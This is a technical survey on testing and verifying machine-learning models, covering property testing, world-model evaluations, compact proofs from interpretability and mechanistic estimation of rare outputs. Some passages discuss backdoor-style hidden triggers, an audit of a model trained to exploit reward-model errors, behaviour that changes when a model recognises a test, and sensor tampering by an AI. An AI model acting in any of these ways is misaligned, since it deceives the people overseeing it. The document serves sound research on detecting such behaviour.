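All these guarantees are unusually strong because they assume nothing about the model, but their assumptions about the task limit where they apply. For example, no one knows how to split the question of whether a customer deserves a refund into random, unrelated conversations whose answers combine to give the right one. For most tasks that people give language models, a model that passes the test is still only approximately correct.

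### The cost of testing independence

Assuming that a customer's answers to different survey questions are independent reduced the number of surveys needed from about 10^17 to about 1,000. A tester might hope to check independence first and then use the smaller test.

Suppose the model produces only a fixed, randomly chosen half of the 2^100 possible sets of answers, each equally often. Its distribution is far from every distribution with independent answers. But, as with the discount codes, the tester can't detect this until surveys start to repeat, which takes around 2^50, or 10^15, surveys. So testing whether n yes-or-no features are independent takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, about as many as the original problem takes without assuming independence.

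A tester needs fewer samples if it only has to detect differences that a limited class of yes-or-no rules can reveal. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in how often any rule in the class returns "yes". In one of its examples, doctors want to know whether some short decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among patients with a disease. If the class has VC dimension v, on the order of v/ε² samples are enough, however many features there are.

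For the survey, the class could contain every rule about the answers to two questions, such as "yes to question 3 and no to question 40". There are 19,800 of these rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, with the same allowance for many claims as before, about 2,700 surveys are enough to estimate how often each rule holds, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within five percentage points of the true value. If the shop will use the surveys only to study pairs of answers, these estimates are all it needs.

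The test misses any dependence that appears only in groups of more than two answers. For example, a model could answer the first two questions at random and answer "yes" to the third exactly when the first two answers agree. Every pair of answers would look independent, even though the first two together determine the third. Bun and colleagues note that widening the class to include any rule a reasonably small program could compute requires only polynomially many samples, but searching through all those rules could take far too much computation.

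### What a passed test supports

A test that checks a function on few inputs can show only that the function is close to one with the assumed structure. It cannot distinguish a compact procedure from the same procedure with a single exception, so the MIT notes describe a test for closeness to linearity instead of exact linearity.

"Close" is also relative to a distribution of inputs. The linearity test samples inputs uniformly, so a function that is wrong on 1% of them could be wrong on almost everything users ask if nearly all their questions fall within that 1%. Self-correction, when available, handles this. Without it, the tester knows only that the assumption nearly holds on inputs drawn from the test's distribution.

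Passing the linearity test also reveals little about the mechanism, since a lookup table for a linear function passes as reliably as a circuit that computes it. The mechanism matters if the tester wants to predict what happens after someone retrains the model, connects it to new tools or uses part of it for another purpose.

### Testing whether a sequence model keeps track of a state

The streets of Manhattan form a finite-state machine whose states are intersections. A language model that writes turn-by-turn directions through them would work anywhere on the map if it tracked its position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of such tracking in the model's outputs.

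Two tests check whether a model tracks its position. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should allow some continuations after one route that it rules out after the other. Automata theory uses these conditions to define when two histories lead to the same state.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. The models' preferred next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. But a model trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent in only about a tenth of cases. A model trained on random walks did so in about half, and it distinguished different intersections almost perfectly. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the turns that the shortest-route model allowed. The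 map contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others at impossible angles.

The high score for legal turns was misleading because the same turn is often legal at many intersections, so a model can confuse two places and still give a legal direction in both. This confusion mattered when the researchers forced detours. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. This weakness was detectable from the tests of state structure but not from the ordinary accuracy score.

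A second study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to follow some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The researchers train the model further on a few examples of a new task, then look at how it extends them to new inputs. Many extensions fit so few examples, so the one the model produces reveals its bias. The researchers need permission to train the model, but they don't need to read its weights.

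Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits, and it predicted the positions of planets very accurately. They then trained it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law determines from the masses and the distance. Its predictions followed no sensible law. A program that searches for formulas to fit data produced a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards were different.

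These results show that accurate predictions don't imply the expected structure, but they don't show that transformers can't learn it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed an orbit model's training so that it predicted continuous positions from noisy inputs, and the model learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, which they found by examining its activations. The model's design and training therefore affected which process it learned for predicting orbits.

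A model that fails Vafa and colleagues' tests doesn't track intersections reliably, but it may use some other process that is good enough for ordinary journeys. All these models were also small and trained for a single task, so their scores are weak evidence about a large commercial model.

### Theorems that infer a world model from competence

Some researchers reason in the other direction, from broad success to the structure behind it. A thermostat connected to a heater keeps a room warm, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it chills the room. *Math for AI safety* uses this example to introduce a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. According to the theorem, an agent that kept making good decisions after many such changes, when told about each one, would have to respond as though it knew what causes what.

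The proof shows how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent picks one of two treatments for patients of two types, and its only goal is to cure them. Treatment B cures 40% of patients of either type, and treatment A never cures type 0. The tester varies the share of type 1 patients and sees that the agent switches from B to A when the share passes one half. The agent must rate the two treatments equally at that point, so it is acting as if A cures 80% of type 1 patients. Repeating this with other changes recovers a causal model of everything that affects the goal. If the agent's decisions are only slightly worse than the best ones, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

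Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent is competent at a large enough family of such goals, an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability of each outcome of each action in its environment. For goals with n steps, the error in each estimate is on the order of 1/√n.

A tester who wants to use these theorems must first establish their premise, that the agent is competent over an entire family of goals or interventions. That is a claim about a very large number of cases, and the reason for wanting a theorem was that such claims are hard to check. Extracting the causal model also assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if the tester saw only sampled actions.

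Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the premise is unrealistic in any case. They prove that no imperfect agent of a simple kind can stay within a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on goals of unlimited length. Small faults can compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best to get through a certain step would succeed less than 1% as often if it had to repeat that step 500 times.

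They therefore certify one transition at a time, where a transition is one outcome of an action in a given state. Suppose an agent retries card payments that go through 73% of the time. The tester gives it nine attempts and a choice of two goals, exactly six successes or exactly seven. Seven is the better choice if the probability of success is above 0.7. The tester then offers seven or eight, and seven is better if the probability is below 0.8. An agent that chooses seven both times is acting as if the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the tester estimates it as the midpoint, 0.75.

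With n attempts, a perfect agent's choices determine the probability to within 1/(2(n + 1)), which shrinks faster than 1/√n. An imperfect agent adds an error roughly proportional to its failure rate. For goals of 100 steps, Lu and colleagues bounded the error at 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 points for the earlier theorem.

The procedure has a serious drawback for a tester who knows little about the environment. It certifies a transition by comparing the range implied by the agent's choices with the true probability, which the tester must already know from a simulator or from records. The procedure can show that the agent acts in accordance with that probability, but the tester can't learn the probability from it.

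Lu and colleagues illustrate the method in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agents usually reached the key and the door by nearly the shortest route but often went in circles when looking for the pen and paper, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers had built the agents to plan with an explicit map of estimated probabilities. The experiment doesn't show that success on separate transitions would combine as well in a neural network that might not plan this way.

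None of these theorems shows where the extracted model is, or whether the agent contains anything like it. *Math for AI safety* makes this point about Richens and Everitt's result. The payment agent might store an answer to each of the tester's questions and have no estimate of the probability.

### Goals and planning errors

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. So an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the agent planned badly with an accurate model or planned well with a wrong one.

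The extraction methods all assume that the tester knows the agent's goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer both.

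Suppose the shop's assistant grants too many refunds. It might want to follow the policy and be bad at applying it, or it might want to please customers and be good at that. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three extreme explanations are always available as well:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its goal is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst action for its goal, and its goal is to avoid doing what it does.
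- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward it receives.

All three fit any behaviour perfectly, so observing more behaviour can't eliminate them. A preference for simple explanations can't either, because each needs only a few more bits than a description of the behaviour itself, which makes it nearly as simple as an explanation can be. The true account of a person's values and mistakes is probably more complicated, so choosing it requires some further assumption about which actions are errors.

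The ambiguity is harmless for checking present behaviour, because every explanation implies the same actions in the situations observed. It becomes a problem when the developer improves the model's planning. If the assistant's goal was to follow the policy but it applied the policy badly, it would then grant fewer wrongful refunds, whereas if its goal was to please customers, it might find more ways to grant them.

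## Testing the process through internals and training records

A tester can't tell from the shop assistant's answers whether it has a wrong goal or plans badly, but its weights or training records might show which. A tester with the weights can prove a limit on the model's error rate, calculate how often it will fail, or look for an internal signal that accompanies failure.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

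The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it follows. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

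Each network has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the input tokens. The researchers found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The network then outputs the number with the most weight. For example, if the input is 50, 20, 49, 3, then 50 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 49, while 20 and 3 get almost none.

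This structure makes most of the 16.8 million runs unnecessary. Gross and colleagues proved that such a network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. That leaves on the order of 64^3, or 262,000, cases to check. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for example by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and considering only the worst of them.

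| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Use the full account, with a crude allowance for small errors | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is certain. For measuring average accuracy, though, 18,400 random tests are hard to improve on, because they estimate any failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

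The proof is more useful for a claim about every input. An input counts as correct only if the proof certifies it, so a guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified. A tester could find every error by running the network on just those inputs, about a twentieth of the total, whereas a random sample of the same size could miss some errors.

The program that checks the proof takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of the network, and returns a guaranteed limit that is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation only weakens the guarantee or lengthens the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

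### Small errors in deep networks

Any explanation of a trained network leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even in networks with one layer. The product of several matrices determines where the attention head attends, and a simple approximation to that product has a small error. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, understanding a network better would not always shorten the proof.

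Later work has extended the method to other tasks, with smaller reductions in computation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so only 14,400 pairs to try. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

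In both studies, people had to design the proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations at many layers from one list of features, ideally ones that people can recognise. The proof limits the error one layer at a time. If a layer can magnify earlier errors by a factor of K, its error limit is K times the previous layer's limit plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the limit passes 10,000 after 20 layers.

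The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained informative limits for single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. The researchers penalised such overlaps in training, and the resulting crosscoders kept about 60% of a layer's performance when only the strongest feature at each unit remained, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. This makes the proof easier, but they say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

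Another problem is that a description of a stand-in, such as a crosscoder, may not be true of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in five families of open models that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning could change most of the features that interpreters would read. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, whose predictions also changed. The researchers also prove limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates, and further training reduced the limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Existing verification programs can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so the limits apply layer by layer, to regions that the researchers built around the activations from particular rewordings.

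In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Their algorithms search for a circuit that provably agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Like the boxes in Agarwal's experiment, such a region contains infinitely many inputs, but the certificate does not cover inputs outside the region.

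### Calculating an average without running the network

A proof becomes useless when it has to allow for every unlucky combination of errors. A calculation can instead assume that errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and give a best estimate rather than a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates of this kind, which it calls mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, says that the term has no clear definition, but that the central rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The rule covers parts of the model as well as the whole, so an estimator may not assume that two units are correlated just because they were correlated in a sample.

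His example is to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Suppose we factorise 1,000 of these numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. Someone who relies on sampling would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally common and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. On that presumption, the 1,000 results provide no information about the other billion or so numbers. The estimator only replaces its guesses for those 1,000 numbers with the known results, which moves its estimate from 50% to about 50.000002%.

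The second estimate is much better, because the true fraction is extremely close to one half. But it depends on presuming a lack of correlation, which the post notes is unproven, although mathematicians have proved that even and odd are equally common in the long run. For some pairs of numbers the presumption is false, since doubling a number adds one prime factor and always turns an even count into an odd one. ARC holds that whenever such a presumption leads to a bad estimate, someone could point out a structural reason, and a good estimator should be able to use that reason as advice.

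A calculation for a neural network can begin with a single unit, such as a ReLU whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Estimating the unit's average output to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 13,000 random samples. Calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without any sampling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that extends this to multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

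1. Start from the known distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve in every direction.
2. For the first layer, calculate each unit's average and how strongly each pair of units varies together. For more accuracy, calculate similar quantities for groups of three or four units.
3. Use these quantities, called cumulants, to calculate the cumulants of the next layer, and continue to the last layer.
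4. Report the average of each output.

The new algorithm doesn't run any inputs through the network. Sampling does, and with n units per layer, each run takes about n² operations. Reaching a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations in total. The best version of the new algorithm takes about n/ε², a factor of n fewer. The theorem holds when the target error is small and the network has a fixed number of very wide layers with polynomial activation functions.

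The researchers' main experiments used ReLU units, 256 per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked groups of four did worse than sampling. Their code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to the operation count.

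They were particularly interested in rare events, which they represented as an output above a high threshold. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. A set of 5,695 samples would usually contain no such event.

These results are averages over networks with random weights, so they don't establish an advantage for trained models. For example, random weights would almost never produce the extra ReLU unit that reverses a correct answer on a single 40-bit input. An estimator could ignore such units and still have a very low average error over random networks, while missing the exception in every network that had one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't cover trained networks. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random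 one, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the weights stop being random as training proceeds.

The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of questions the shop's customers ask. ARC accepts in its post that only data can reveal how often people ask about refunds, so it proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The justification is that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the customers' questions that way.

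### Rare outputs of trained models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) benchmarks methods for estimating how often trained language models produce rare outputs. The benchmark uses models with one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of random inputs, such as strings of English words. For each combination, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never find an input on which a given token ranked first.

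One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and corrects for the search. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the rare output. Its main version splits the final activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

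Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Neither is mechanistic in ARC's strict sense, because each relies on samples. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Activation extrapolation could still give a positive estimate in that case, if the rare output doesn't depend on the link between the two parts that the method ignores.

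Parulekar and Liu object to how the benchmark scores methods. Its error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, which happens often, so Wu and Hilton first adjust each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester wouldn't know those probabilities for a real model, so they couldn't make the adjustment.

### Reading a hidden switch

Testers can also use internal access less ambitiously, by reading one internal state instead of analysing the whole computation. Srivastava's bounds for black-box testers concern a model with a hidden switch. Srivastava also considers a tester with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the switch is on. The probe's quality, g, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged, minus 1. A probe that is right on 90% of each kind has g = 0.8.

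Anyone who knows these rates can correct for the probe's mistakes. If the probe flags 26% of deployment inputs, and it would flag 10% even if none were triggers, the share of triggers is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8, or 20%. Srivastava's theorem concerns the model's average loss in deployment. To estimate it to within r, with a probability of error of at most h, he claims that it is enough to have

(18/(g²r²)) · ln(12/h)

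samples from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For g = 0.8 and r = h = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each, however rare the triggers are in testing.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because Srivastava lets only the tester with the probe sample deployment inputs. If the black-box tester could also run the model on deployment inputs and score the responses, 738 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality. A tester with a perfect probe but only test inputs would find the switch off almost every time and learn nothing about how often it is on in deployment. The gain in the theorem therefore doesn't come from internal access alone. A probe is still useful when a checker can't recognise harm from the response, for instance if the assistant gives plausible but false advice.

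The proof is also flawed because Srivastava's method for correcting the losses is wrong in general, so the formula remains unproven. Suppose that 10% of the inputs in both samples are triggers, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs. The true average loss is 0.1, but his estimator would approach about 0.012 as the tester collected more samples.

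Measuring the probe's quality also takes tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 known triggers are enough to estimate the share it flags to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger, a tester would have to go through about 7.4 million random inputs to collect that many, and would need some other way to recognise them. The usual alternative is to plant triggers in a model and measure the probe on those. The result applies to the original model only if any natural triggers it has produce internal activity similar to that of the planted ones.

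Changing an internal state can reveal more than reading it. Anthropic suppressed the activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experiment like this can show something about behaviour outside tests without any deployment inputs, but it requires assuming that a model with the activity suppressed behaves as it would if it believed the situation was real.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared auditors with different kinds of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that greater access helps, though only four teams took part. The successful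 teams could also combine interpretability, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

### Competing explanations of one network

Two people can read the same weights and disagree about the mechanism. Before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied the permutation networks, one team had concluded that such networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations, and another had argued that they sort permutations into certain subsets. Both teams had experimental support. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and their account combines parts of the two earlier ones.

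A compact proof can help to settle such disputes. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could get an informative guarantee from their own explanation, but not from either earlier one. A tester who only wants to put an upper bound on the error rate can use any valid proof, even if the explanation behind it isn't the true one. Having the true explanation matters more for predicting what the network will do after further training, because two explanations that lead to the same predictions about the present network may lead to different predictions about the next one.

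A harder problem arises when one network reaches the same output in two different ways. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a random whole number a and check whether a^n leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes whichever a we pick. So does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560. Someone could understand every step of the test and still not know whether a particular number had passed because it was prime or because of this coincidence.

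The post is about an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. An action might look good because it has good results or because it tampers with the sensors. If no efficient method could use the system's internals to tell these cases apart, interpretability would not solve the problem.

Better tests do exist for primes. One uses the fact that if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, 561 can't be prime. The post's author knew of no clear case in which every known method fails to tell two distinct mechanisms apart, but he put the chance that they can always be distinguished well enough to rule out tampering at only about 20%.

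### The difficulty of finding a mechanism

Searching for a mechanism can take more computation than testing. A network with 1,000 components has 2^1,000 possible circuits. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard in the worst case. To certify that the components outside it never change the answer, a tester may have to show that their combined output stays within some range on every input. Agarwal notes that this kind of problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

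The reply is that a tester needs to explain only one network, not all of them. Trained networks may be much easier to explain than the worst case, and a verifying program will accept an explanation found by guesswork. An explanation can also be reused. Gross and colleagues worked out how one network finds the largest of four numbers, then confirmed that the same explanation held for all 151 networks in their study. But these networks are tiny, and no one has shown that finding an explanation remains feasible for a large language model.

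### What training records add

A model's training record can include the data, their order, the training program and copies of the weights saved along the way. This record can help narrow the hypothesis class, because training produces some functions more often than others. For some very small networks, researchers can prove which mechanism training will produce, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. Gross and colleagues cite a proof by Nichani and colleagues that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leads a simplified two-layer transformer to form a known type of circuit for predicting the next token from earlier pairs of tokens.

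Testers can also use the training record to decide where to look for exceptions. Suppose they could assume that a model with 40-bit inputs is correct everywhere except perhaps on one input it memorised in training. If the record lists a million training inputs, those inputs form a certifying set, so testers need a million tests instead of 1.1 trillion. At a cent per test, the cost falls from $11 billion to $10,000. The assumption is far too simple for a language model, which can fail on prompts unlike anything in its training data. But it shows how a fact about training can rule out single exceptions that a limit on the model's size would still allow.

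Training records are most informative when the cause of a behaviour is visible in the data. For example, anyone who read Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuning examples would have seen the wording that a black-box tester would have had to guess. Reading the data won't always work, though. Srivastava cites research on hidden triggers that require no recognisably corrupted examples.

ARC's post gives a more general reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone disguised a model's weights this way, internal access would give the tester no advantage over black-box testing. ARC proposes watching the weights as they change and noting each new structure when it forms, before anything can conceal it. The tester would pass these notes as advice to a mechanistic estimator,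 which would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

The post supports this with the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without any human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, even though these look like an enormous table of numbers. A short description of a network may therefore exist even when no one can find it in the finished weights. However, running this description means repeating the training, so ARC would need descriptions that are longer but quicker to use.

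Wu, Lecomte and colleagues go further and conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including sampling, if it also receives the training history or whatever other process selected the weights. The conjecture, which they call bold, would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing a game. According to ARC's post, the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the author regards continued failure to find one as a serious warning sign.

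A tester also has to know that the training record is genuine. If training is repeatable, the tester can load one saved copy of the weights, run the recorded program on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating every stage takes as much compute as the original training. Repeating a random 1% of the stages takes a hundredth of that and would probably expose a record that was false throughout, but it has a 99% chance of missing a single false stage.
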